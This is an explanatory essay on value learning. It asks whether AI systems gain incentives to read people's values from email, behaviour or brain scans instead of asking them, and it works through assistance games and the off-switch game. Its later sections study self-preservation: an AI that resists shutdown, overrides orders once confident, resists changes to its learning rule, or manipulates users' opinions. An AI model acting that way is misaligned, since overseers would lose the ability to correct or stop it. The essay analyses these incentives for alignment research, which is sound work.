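# Incentives for AI Systems to Read Values Directly from Humans Instead of Asking

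## Asking people what they value and reading it from them

In value learning, an AI system starts out uncertain about what it should pursue and learns this from evidence about people. The system can ask people what they want, or infer it from their purchases, clicks and messages, from signals in their bodies and brains, or from a detailed model of one particular person, with or without permission. Writers on AI safety have compared these methods since at least 2008, partly because a system that can learn what people want without asking may have less reason to listen to them.

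Suppose a user tells an assistant to find her a hotel in Lisbon. The assistant can ask what she wants to spend, search her email for receipts from earlier trips, or, if it has a camera, watch her face as she looks through the photographs. Asking means getting evidence about a person's values from a message she knowingly sends for that purpose, such as an answer, an instruction or a correction. Reading means getting it from anything else, including the receipts and her face. Deferring concerns what the assistant does afterwards. If she says "book the cheap one", a deferring assistant books it even if it estimates that she would be happier in the other hotel.

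Google released an assistant of roughly this kind in January 2026. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how it handles a request for restaurants near the user's hotel. The model searches recent email for details of the trip, checks past restaurant reservations for signs of taste, and can also draw on photos, search queries and YouTube history. Users turn the feature on and choose which apps to connect, so Google has their permission. This still counts as reading rather than asking, because users didn't make those reservations to tell an assistant what they like.

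The same document acknowledges that the model can make mistakes, such as suggesting more concerts because of a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a birthday present for the user's brother. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a man with hundreds of photos of himself at a golf course. The model may conclude that he loves golf, when he goes because he loves his son. Woodward's remedy is to tell the assistant "I don't like golf", but such corrections do not always work. Venkatachary reports that a user can say he doesn't usually eat steak and still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

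The golfer's father has a stated preference, which is what he says he wants, and a revealed preference, which is what his choices suggest he wants. Neither is clearly his real preference. Choices can mislead, since more than one motive could explain the golf photos. Statements can mislead too, because people say what sounds good or answer questions they have never thought about. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the fields behind today's training methods, including economics, philosophy and control theory, each bring their own assumptions about what a preference is. A designer who chooses a source of evidence usually adopts one of those assumptions too.

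### Why learn values at all

The alternative is to write the values down. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much people want them. Here, it should score possible worlds by how much happiness they contain. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term. Defining it through other human concepts doesn't solve the problem, because those concepts must also be defined, down to mathematical operators and memory addresses.

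Programmers can substitute a goal that is easier to measure than what they value, and the machine then optimises that goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up. Soares makes the general point in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, but the program could be a poor match for what people intended.

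Proposals for getting human values into a machine by some indirect route go back to about 2004, according to LessWrong's *Value learning*, an entry in the wiki of a forum where much of this discussion took place. The name and the formal version came from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey's agent has no single utility function. It has a probability distribution over many candidates, and it revises the probabilities as it observes more. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on the proposal, describes the rule for choosing an action in words, and it comes out as follows:

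value of action a = sum over futures h of [ P(h given a) × sum over utility functions U of ( P(U given h) × U(h) ) ]

Here h is a complete history of what the agent observes and does. The agent scores each possible future with every candidate utility function and weights each score by how probable that candidate would be given that future. It then weights the total by how likely the action is to lead to that future.

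The assistant revises its probabilities by Bayesian updating, in which a candidate gains probability to the extent that it makes the evidence more likely than its rivals do. For the traveller in Lisbon, the assistant might start with two candidates, "comfort matters most" and "price matters most", at 50% each, and then find a run of receipts from four-star hotels. If such receipts turn up for 80% of travellers who care most about comfort and 20% of those who care most about price, the probability of "comfort" rises to 80%. But if her employer paid for all those trips, the receipts are about equally likely under both candidates, and the probability should stay near 50%. So the conclusion depends at least as much on how the assistant thinks the receipts came about as on the receipts.

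Dewey's rule treats both an answer and a receipt as observations, which differ only in how much they change the probabilities and in the resources needed to get them. A designer who wants the system to prefer asking has to add that preference or show that it follows from something else.

The rule does distinguish value learning from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward signal. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the value-learning part of Bostrom's twelfth chapter, gives the example of an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as evidence of something hidden, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence less reliable. One reader of the guide rejected this distinction, arguing that saying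 "friendly" is what puts an example into the training data, so a system that learns to predict the label could just as well learn to extort it. The reply was that the distinction depends entirely on whether the system takes the word to be a consequence of the good thing or its cause. That seems right, but it describes the desired system without explaining how to train it.

The guide also mentions that a value learner may do things it does not expect its owner to call friendly, if it judges that the values it has learned support them. This failure to defer comes from the same feature that makes the system hard to fool.

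### The assistance game

In Dewey's proposal, the person is part of the environment the agent observes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player in a model they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values.

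The model was a response to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function (the machine-learning name for much the same thing as a utility function) from her behaviour, assuming that she behaves optimally or nearly so. Applying this directly has two flaws, according to the paper. The first is that a robot that watches someone get her morning coffee and adopts her reward function would want coffee for itself. The model avoids this by having the robot and the person share a reward, so that the robot always aims to get her what she wants. The second is that people don't teach well by behaving efficiently. Someone who makes her coffee as usual while the robot watches doesn't show it where the spare beans are, or what to do if the pot stays on the heating plate too long. A good teacher would explain those things, and a good pupil would ask questions, such as what the button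 with the steam symbol does.

The paper illustrates this with a small example. A human and a robot make office supplies, and θ is the weight she gives to paperclips, with 1 − θ for staples. She moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot sees her choice, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, which is worth 1.00. But the robot then infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while a person acting as if no robot were watching would do so only when θ is exactly 1/2.

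The paper then reports simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator who only maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. A demonstrator who chose a path to help the robot learn also visited the other good areas, which gave the robot a better estimate on every measure.

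This is an argument for asking over reading, if asking includes teaching. Someone's behaviour can carry more information when she shapes it as a message than when she has no audience. But the argument makes two strong assumptions, that the human knows her own θ exactly and that she can work out how the robot will interpret her. The father at the golf course may know his own θ, but he is unlikely to be able to work out how a robot would interpret him.

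However, the paper also proves that there is always a best joint strategy in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the state of the world and its current belief about θ. Under that strategy, a robot that formed its belief from old receipts would act just like one that formed the same belief by asking.

### From instructions to emulations

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models every kind of evidence a value learner could use as a person's choice from a set of options. A spoken instruction is a choice among things the person could have said, and pressing the off switch is a choice over leaving the robot running. The state in which people have left a room also counts, because it results from one course of action among many. The learner assumes that the probability of a person choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward, and infers the reward from the choice. This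 common mathematical form makes it possible to compare how much information different kinds of evidence provide, but it has no term for what a person gives up by providing the evidence.

The table below ranks eight sources from least to most invasive, with the traveller in Lisbon as the example.

| Source | Example | Does she choose to disclose it? | Does she know? | Does it affect her body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
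| Instruction | "Stay under €120 a night" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer | She replies to a question about her budget | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correction | She tells the assistant she prefers a window seat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Observed choice | She picks the smaller of two hotels | Not as a message | Usually | No |
| Interaction log | Searches, viewing time, abandoned bookings | Rarely | Often not in detail | No |
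| Bodily signal | Heart rate or pupil size as she looks at photos | Rarely | Depends on the sensor | Slightly, if she wears one |
| Brain recording | Activity picked up by a headset or an implant | She may agree to the device | Of the device, perhaps not of the inference | Yes, and an implant takes surgery |
| Emulation | A model predicts which hotel she would pick | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Only if building it takes a scan |

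"Invasive" can mean that the person did not choose to disclose something, that she does not know she is disclosing it, or that the method physically affects her. The ranking combines all three, though they often don't occur together. A volunteer with a brain implant has had surgery, but she may know exactly what the researchers record and have agreed to all of it. A website that times how long she looks at each hotel doesn't physically affect her, but she may not know it is timing her. An emulation, a model detailed enough to predict what a particular person would answer or choose, is at the bottom of the table, yet someone could build a crude one from her old messages without her knowing.

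Permission also makes the column about choice harder to fill in. A user who connects her email to an assistant has chosen to give access, but she has probably not gone through ten years of receipts and decided which of her habits to reveal. A single message can also contain both an answer and evidence to be read. If she types "under €120", that is her answer, but an assistant could also read her values from the hour she typed it and the two higher figures she deleted first.

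### An early argument over brain scans

People noticed the choice between asking and reading before any system could do much of either. In August 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the AI safety field, published the essay "Mirrors and Paintings". *So you build the AI with a kind of forward reference*, a later discussion of it, sums up the proposal as teaching a computer to look at human brains and deduce morality from them. Yudkowsky wanted the process to start from the state of the brains themselves, which the AI might scan with nanotechnology or infer from behaviour with superhuman precision, rather than pass through what his essay calls the "noisy, blurry, destructive filter of human beings trying to guess their own morals".

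In a LessWrong comment thread from around 2011, *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?*, one participant suggested training an AI to understand its designers' ideals, much as one trains software to read handwriting, and above all training it to ask when a case was ambiguous. Another objected, linking to Yudkowsky's essay and saying that if you have to answer the AI's questions, you have already gone wrong.

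The first participant had worked in software testing and wanted to know how anyone would check the scanner. Suppose the AI reports that he really wants to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denies it. The AI might know him better than he knows himself, or the scanner might have a bug. He saw no way to compare the scan with introspection unless the AI asked him questions. He thought no one should trust values extrapolated from scans until scans had done better than introspection for decades.

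His opponent did not accept people's answers as the standard. He said that the AI has to give better answers even where the person disagrees, and that some questions cannot be put to a human at all. He therefore wanted to make the AI correct on theoretical grounds and test it only where testing is possible. This argument has some force, because if what people say is always the standard, reading their values can at best match their answers and would only save time. But nobody had the theory this approach required. Others in the thread objected that full brain scanning would arrive well after human-level AI, so a plan that needed scanning first would come too late.

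The tester then offered a version he found fairly persuasive, in which people would program the AI to be a provably good scientist, let it design the scanner, and spot-check its results. His opponent called this "much closer" but said he had no idea what kind of system could fill that role. Even in this version, the AI would run behavioural experiments on people to calibrate its models of their brains, so what people do and say would still be the check on the scanner's findings.

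## When reading a person is worth more than asking

Decision theorists have a standard way to work out what a piece of evidence is worth before anyone collects it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set it out for statistical samples in 1961, and Ronald Howard defined the more general value of information in 1966. Evidence is useful to a decision-maker if it might lead to a better choice. So its value is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing it, minus the expected payoff of choosing now:

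value of a signal = sum over possible results s of [ P(s) × best expected payoff given s ] − best expected payoff now

The decision-maker then subtracts the cost of getting the signal. Like Dewey's rule, the formula treats an answer and a receipt as the same kind of signal, so a system that follows it will choose between asking and reading based on accuracy and cost.

### Two hotels

Suppose the assistant has narrowed its search in Lisbon to two hotels, A and B. Given what it knows so far, the traveller wants A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Booking the right one is worth 10 to her and booking the wrong one is worth −10. All the numbers are invented. If the assistant books now, it should book A, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

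Suppose an AI system is booking a hotel for a user, and the right hotel is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. It could ask her which she wants. People sometimes misread the options or reply before thinking, so her answer might be right only 90% of the time. Booking the hotel she names would then have an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the interruption. The system could instead search her email and past bookings. If that identifies the right hotel 97% of the time, the expected value is 9.4, or 9.2 after subtracting 0.2 for the search.

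| What the assistant does | Expected payoff | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books now | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Asks, then books | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Reads, then books | 9.4 | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| Does both, then books | 9.4 | 1.2 | 8.2 |

The last row assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, so that a misleading email doesn't make a mistaken answer any more or less likely.

Doing both is worse than only reading, because once the assistant has read her email, no answer she could give would change the booking. Suppose the email points to B and she then says A. After the email, B is about 22 times as likely as A. Her answer favors A by 9 to 1, which still leaves B at about 70%. If the email points to A and she says B, A is still about 84% likely. The same arithmetic underlies the off-switch game, a model of a machine that decides whether to let a person turn it off.

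If the assistant asks first, reading keeps some of its value. After an answer the assistant expects 8, and reading would raise that to 9.4, so reading is still worth 1.4, or 1.2 after the 0.2 deduction for reading. The 1.4 is an average. Reading is worth about 0.8 if the user named A, which the assistant already thought more likely, and about 2.3 if she named B. The assistant therefore gains most from reading a user who has just given an answer it didn't expect.

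The result that her answer is worthless after a reading doesn't depend much on whether her errors are independent of the email's. Even in the case most favourable to asking, where she answers correctly every time the email misleads, she is still wrong in 10% of all cases and the email in only 3%. When they disagree, the email is usually right, so the assistant should still follow it. Her answer could become useful if the assistant had some way to tell when the email is unreliable. For example, if the assistant notices that an employer paid for her earlier trips, it should no longer treat this reading as 97% accurate. If the reading's accuracy is below about 93%, her answer could change some bookings, and below about 89% it would sometimes be worth the trouble of asking.

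Asking scores higher than reading only if the assistant's objective also subtracts more than 2.2 for the harm to her of being read, since reading scores 9.2 and asking scores 7.

### What favours each channel

At these prices, reading is worth more than asking whenever it is more than 86% accurate, even though her answers are right 90% of the time. The old argument over brain scans was about whether a machine could know someone better than he knows himself, but a system that weighs costs may prefer to read even if it can't know him better.

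Reading a person is not always more accurate than asking them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2020) cites an earlier study suggesting that people want their self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves. A car that learned from its owner's driving would miss this preference, which it might have discovered by asking.

The higher the stakes, the more accuracy matters relative to cost. If the right hotel were worth only 1 and the wrong one −1, asking would yield 0.8 and cost 1, so the assistant would do better to guess. Reading would still be worthwhile, yielding 0.74 after costs. So on small decisions, such a system reads instead of asking. If the accuracies were reversed, with answers right 97% of the time and readings 90%, asking would be better once the payoffs exceeded about 5.7 in either direction.

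The tenth question in a day annoys people more than the first, but an AI system that reads someone's email once can use what it learns in many later decisions. So even if asking and reading are equally burdensome for the first booking, reading will probably be less burdensome by the fiftieth.

In an assistance game, the assistant receives the same reward as the human, so if she dislikes being read, its reward falls too. But this works only if the designers include a term for that dislike in the assistant's model of her reward; otherwise the harm counts as zero. With that term included, the assistant can allow for the harm even when it doesn't know how a particular user feels. Suppose one traveller in ten would suffer a harm of 25 from being read and the rest none. The expected harm is 2.5, above the threshold of 2.2, so the assistant should ask.

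A large enough benefit can still outweigh a harm counted this way. If the payoffs in the example rise to 100 and −100, reading beats asking by 14.8, and a harm of 2.5 no longer changes which option is better. Someone who thinks of privacy as a right would say that it shouldn't be weighed against benefits at all.

### Free information

Suppose reading a person took no time or resources. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that when evidence takes nothing to obtain, a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at it before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

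In the proof, someone who chooses now has to pick a single action to cover every result the evidence might have shown. Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each result, and could still pick that same single action every time, so looking first is at least as good. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, expresses this as the fact that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Looking is strictly better unless one action is best whatever the evidence shows, as it is for the assistant that has already read the email and is thinking of asking.

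A value learner therefore never expects reading one more email to make things worse, apart from the resources that reading uses. But several of the theorem's assumptions are doubtful when the evidence is about a person.

One assumption is that learning something doesn't change what the outcomes are worth. Schwarz gives a counterexample in which a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first look up who the villain is. The information is free, but it spoils the novel. Likewise, a traveller who finds out that the assistant went through her email may enjoy her hotel less, even if it is the right one for her.

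Good's argument also requires that the facts stay the same whether or not anyone looks. In another of Schwarz's cases, a predictor has filled two boxes with money according to whether she expected you to look out of the window, and looking lowers your expected winnings from $1 to 50 cents. More realistically, hotels might raise their prices when they expect assistants to know their customers' budgets.

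Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* questions a different assumption, that the decision-maker is certain it will update correctly on what it learns. An agent that gives some probability to updating incorrectly can be rationally required to turn down free information, even if it would in fact update correctly. A gambler might refuse to listen to a charming stranger at the racetrack for this reason. The software tester who worried about a bug in the brain scanner had a similar reason for caution, and a well-designed value learner might too.

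*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to noisy evidence that the learner is unsure of. But *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem fails for agents whose probabilities are imprecise, under the plausible decision theories for such agents.

For value learning, the theorem's most important limit is that it covers only someone who decides for herself whether to learn more. Neth notes that Good pointed out in 1974 that the argument fails when one person decides whether *another* should learn more before acting. In the hotel example, a traveller who knows she wants A gets 10 if the assistant books now, because it books A. If it reads her email first, it has a 3% chance of misreading her and booking B, so her expected payoff falls to 9.4, even if the reading is free. The assistant, which doesn't know what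 she wants, expects the same reading to raise her payoff from 2 to 9.4. Both expectations are correct given what each of them knows. A traveller who wanted B would welcome the reading, since without it she is sure to get the wrong hotel. So Good's theorem can give a system a reason to read someone without giving that person a reason to allow it.

### Two tests on a diagram

A designer needs probabilities and payoffs to do these calculations, and they are often unknown. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how much a designer can work out without them by using a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility, and nodes for every other relevant variable. Arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

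The test for value of information applies to any variable that the decision doesn't affect. The designer adds an arrow from the variable to the decision, then checks whether the agent could learn something about its utility from the variable, given everything else it observes. To check this, the designer traces paths through the diagram, ignoring the direction of the arrows. An observed variable blocks a path if it lies in the middle of a causal chain or is the common cause of two others. If two arrows on the path meet at a variable, the path is open only if the agent observes that variable or one of its effects. If no open path connects the variable being tested to a part of the utility that the decision can influence, that variable has no value of information, whatever the probabilities and utilities in the diagram.

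*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The system can't observe her physical activity, so the step count from her fitness tracker is useful to it. An estimate of how far she walked, calculated only from the step count, wouldn't help further, because the information it carries about her activity is already in the step count.

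In the hotel example, what the traveller wants affects her email, her answer and the payoff from the booking. When the assistant observes the email, a path is still open from her answer, through what she wants, to the payoff, so the diagram allows her answer to have value. With the numbers above, it has none. Both results can hold because a variable passes the test if *some* set of numbers would make it worth observing. The 2021 paper acknowledges that its tests can't compare the strengths of incentives. The tests also require the designer to know the causal structure, and they cover only a single decision.

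The diagram alone is enough to settle one case. If the assistant could observe directly what she wants, that node would block the path, and her answer would have no value, whatever the numbers were. If the reading were very good but imperfect, the value of asking would depend on the numbers.

The other test is for an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when an agent can affect its utility by influencing some variable. Formally, the incentive is present if, under every optimal policy, the choice of decision would still make a difference to expected utility when the decision affects that one variable separately from everything else. In the diagram, the incentive is possible exactly when a path along the arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

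The paper applies this to a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect her opinions and her opinions affect what she clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change them. For example, it might show her posts that stir strong emotions if that makes her clicks easier to predict. It has no such incentive for the opinions she started with, because it can't affect them. The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of her preferences predicts. The system then gains nothing by changing her opinions, provided the model reads her well enough to predict what she would have clicked on before the system influenced her.

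The same test would also flag a hotel assistant whose utility is the rating she gives after her stay. It could book either hotel and then persuade her that she had always wanted the one it booked. But the test doesn't account for side effects. If reading her values harms her and that harm doesn't affect the utility node, the diagram shows no incentive either to harm her or to avoid harming her.

### When to stop asking, and what to collect first

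Roboticists have put some of this into practice, mostly with robots that learn a reward function by showing a person two possible movements and asking which is better. Each answer updates the robot's estimate of how much weight the person gives to features such as speed or distance from obstacles.

Some questions are useless to ask, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions*. A household robot that is unsure how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, might try to halve the range by asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody could answer. The paper shows that a popular method for choosing questions gives its top score to a question whose options are identical. It instead proposes choosing the question with the highest expected information gain, which equals the robot's uncertainty about what the user will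 say minus her own uncertainty when she answers. This favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the user finds easy to give. In user studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm, participants rated these questions as significantly easier.

The paper then gives each question a cost, which can include the time it takes to answer, how many similar ones she has already seen, and how hard it is to interpret. The robot should stop asking if and only if every available question has a cost greater than its information gain. It doesn't need to check whether a longer series of questions would be worthwhile when no single question is. The paper assumes that her answers are independent of each other given what she wants, so a series can't provide more information than the total its questions would provide separately. Researchers have since used similar comparisons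 to decide when a language-model assistant should ask for clarification.

This rule measures information in bits, not payoff. After the assistant has read the traveller's email, her answer to a question would still give the assistant about 0.07 bits on average, even though that answer can't change the booking. If the penalty for asking were small enough, a robot following the rule would keep asking questions to no purpose. The shortcut of evaluating one question at a time also fails for payoffs. After the reading, one answer doesn't raise the expected payoff, but two independent answers together raise it by about 0.3, because they would outweigh the email if both contradicted it. If each question lowers the payoff by 0.1, the assistant should be willing to ask twice, even though asking only once is a waste.

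Bıyık and colleagues (2020) also let the robot learn from demonstrations, in which a person steers it through the task and it doesn't have to choose any questions. They prove that collecting demonstrations first and asking questions afterwards yields at least as much information as the reverse order. They argue that a demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, while the robot can choose better questions once it has seen the demonstrations.

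The theorem assumes that the person is more likely to give a demonstration the higher its reward, following the same exponential rule as in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. It also assumes that each demonstration depends only on what she wants, that each answer depends only on what she wants and the question, and that the robot always picks the question with the highest information gain. The underlying model treats reward as a weighted sum of features that the robot already knows. The proof is straightforward for a single question but seems less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question without looking ahead, which doesn't always produce the most informative series.

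A demonstration is a deliberate message, so it doesn't count as reading. But the paper says the result generalises to passive sources of information, which would include old receipts and interaction logs. The advice would then be to read first and ask about whatever is still unclear. This order is best for gathering information, but not necessarily for the person. If being read harms her, there is a case for asking first, since her answer might make the reading unnecessary.

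In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, repeated 100 times on each of four tasks, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Having a demonstration at all mattered more than the order. On three tasks, a robot that started with one learned as much from 10 questions as a robot without one did from 20 to 35. But on a task with a robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, starting with three led to slower learning than starting with one. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees an improvement only by the learner's own estimate, and the robot presumably gave the poor demonstrations too much weight.

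The researchers also had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each participant used two methods, one with five demonstrations and one with a single demonstration and 15 questions. They thought the robot did the task better after the questions, and more of them would choose that method again. Many had struggled to steer the arm. Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that they didn't reach for the target at all when the obstacle was closer than in training. But participants didn't find the method with questions significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for the robot to work out its next question.

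## Why a machine that has read enough stops deferring

In the hotel example, once the assistant has read the traveller's email, no answer from her would change the booking. At worst, she has a bad night. But an order to stop is also a message from a person, and a machine that has read enough can likewise conclude that the order gives it no reason to change what it is doing.

### The off-switch game

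*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a shutdown order as a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human. It is considering an action, and she knows what that action is worth to her, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

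Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 6. Waiting has an expected payoff of 8, because she will stop the robot if the action is bad. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is 2. For a rational human the general formula is:

gain from waiting = the smaller of [ P(action is good) × average benefit if good ] and [ P(action is bad) × average harm if bad ]

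The robot's expected gain from deferring to the human is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to Good's theorem, since the human's decision gives the robot evidence about whether the action is good, and the robot loses nothing by waiting for it. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to wait for her.

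As the robot becomes more confident, the gain from waiting shrinks. At 99% it is 0.1, and at 100% it is zero, so the robot is indifferent, and any chance of human error makes acting the better choice. If the human gives the wrong order 10% of the time, a robot that is 80% sure still waits, for a payoff of 7 rather than 6. A robot that is 95% sure acts, because acting is worth 9 and waiting only 8.5. In this example, the robot stops waiting once it is more confident that the action is right than that she will give the right order. People would sometimes want this. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

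For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², the paper separates the two effects:

gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly her decision responds to the action's value, on average) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains because she doesn't overrule it at random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if she did. Reading reduces σ², so the first term shrinks, and if she sometimes makes mistakes, the total eventually becomes negative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) dropped the bell-curve assumption, allowed any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

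A designer could keep σ² high by making the robot less confident than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that it made the robot less useful, especially when the robot had many actions to choose from. The result also assumes a robot that is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that nobody yet knows how to build one.

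In its conclusion, the off-switch paper acknowledges another limitation. In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them, and only then decide whether to act. Reading values directly from humans provides such a source. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a separate condition for deference, alongside a well-calibrated machine and a sufficiently rational human.

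### Six policies

Yudkowsky's version of the problem appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. In it, an AI starts with three equally likely candidate utility functions, and no single outcome is close to the best under all three. It begins to pursue the first, then sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It believes they know which candidate is right, so it rules out the first and gives each of the other two a probability of 50%.

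The machine can now carry on with the first candidate, switch to the second or third, pursue the best compromise between the second and third, or shut down and let people pursue their own values.

Suppose the compromise is worth 4 whichever candidate is right. Committing to one candidate is worth 10 if it is the right one and −4 if it isn't, an average of 3. People are less capable than the AI, but they know what they want, so leaving things to them is worth 7. The AI therefore shuts down. In general, shutting down beats the compromise when:

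½ U₂(compromise) + ½ U₃(compromise) < ½ U₂(what people do if U₂ is right) + ½ U₃(what people do if U₃ is right)

People can satisfy this condition even if they fall well short of what the AI could achieve, but not if the compromise is good enough. For example, if the only candidates are paperclips and staples, a universe filled half with each will probably score higher than anything people would do.

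Then Yudkowsky adds a sixth policy, in which the AI avoids being shut down, gathers as much evidence as it can about which candidate is right, and pursues that one. If the evidence settles the question, this policy is worth 10, compared with 7 for deferring and 4 for acting on current beliefs. With these payoffs, an AI that commits to whichever candidate the evidence favours does better than one that shuts down, as long as the evidence favours the right candidate more than about 79% of the time.

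Asking people would serve the AI just as well as reading what they have written, if they answered. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it that it should let them switch it off, because otherwise it will never be sure of the colour. It asks them what the colour is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. People trying to switch the AI off could refuse to answer, but they would find it much harder to stop it from reading everything they had already written.

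### Why the problem starts early

The argument applies to an AI even before it has finished reading. It can only get the 10 if it is still running when the evidence comes in, so if it knows it will probably learn enough, it has a reason to protect itself while it is still uncertain. Arbital's entry argues that if people can predict that the AI will want to run things by itself once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently advanced AI can predict this too, and will act as if it had already seen the evidence. The same reasoning gives it a motive to resist changes to the rule it uses to learn values.

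This motive doesn't appear in the original off-switch game because that game lasts only one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a game of 100 rounds in which the robot has two possible actions. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that the first action is bad. But the second might be good, and there are 99 rounds left, so the robot stays on and proposes the second.

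Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving her a third reply, "wait", for when she wants to hear another proposal. An order to switch off therefore means that nothing the robot could do is worth doing. This works only as long as the robot trusts her judgement. If it knows that she sometimes switches it off by mistake, it may ignore her again, and if each question carries a penalty, it will sometimes act without asking. They find it somewhat reassuring that a robot that ignores the order usually pauses and doesn't carry out the action she has just rejected. In Yudkowsky's scenario, though, the AI would use that pause to read values directly from humans.

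### Hiding the answer from the machine

Arbital's entry explains why designers can't keep an AI deferring by making it believe that it can never find out which candidate is right. The AI defers because it expects people to act differently depending on whether the second or third candidate is right, so it can learn which is right by watching what they do.

Suppose instead that people would do the same thing in both cases. The AI could do that thing itself, so its best compromise would be worth at least as much as shutting down. If the right candidate has no connection to human behaviour, people know nothing that would help the AI, so it has no reason to defer to them. It would average over the candidates and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal.

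Watching people can still leave doubts that a question would settle. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for a person who acts optimally, in cases where one goal's best actions are all among another goal's best actions. Suppose only one action is best for her true goal, while that action and one other are equally good for a rival goal. A robot that starts out giving each goal a 50% chance and sees her take the shared action becomes only about 67% confident in her true goal. The robot still has a reason to listen to her if she can resolve the remaining doubt and it can't do so without her, but doubt that neither of them can resolve gives it no such reason.

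### When this becomes a catastrophe

So far the argument shows only that the AI would stop deferring. This could end in catastrophe only if the AI can prevent people from shutting it down. Three other conditions also matter: its objective leaves out the harm of reading people, it can read them without permission, and its final estimate of their values is badly wrong. The table shows how the example changes when one of these three conditions does not hold.

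| Situation | What reading first is worth to the AI | What the AI does | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 10 | Avoids shutdown and reads | It pursues the wrong values and they can't stop it |
| The objective counts a harm of 4 from reading | 6 | Shuts down | They pursue their own values |
| It can't read without permission, and they refuse | Not available | Shuts down | They pursue their own values |
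| Its final estimate is right | 10 | Avoids shutdown and reads | They get what they value but lose the final say |

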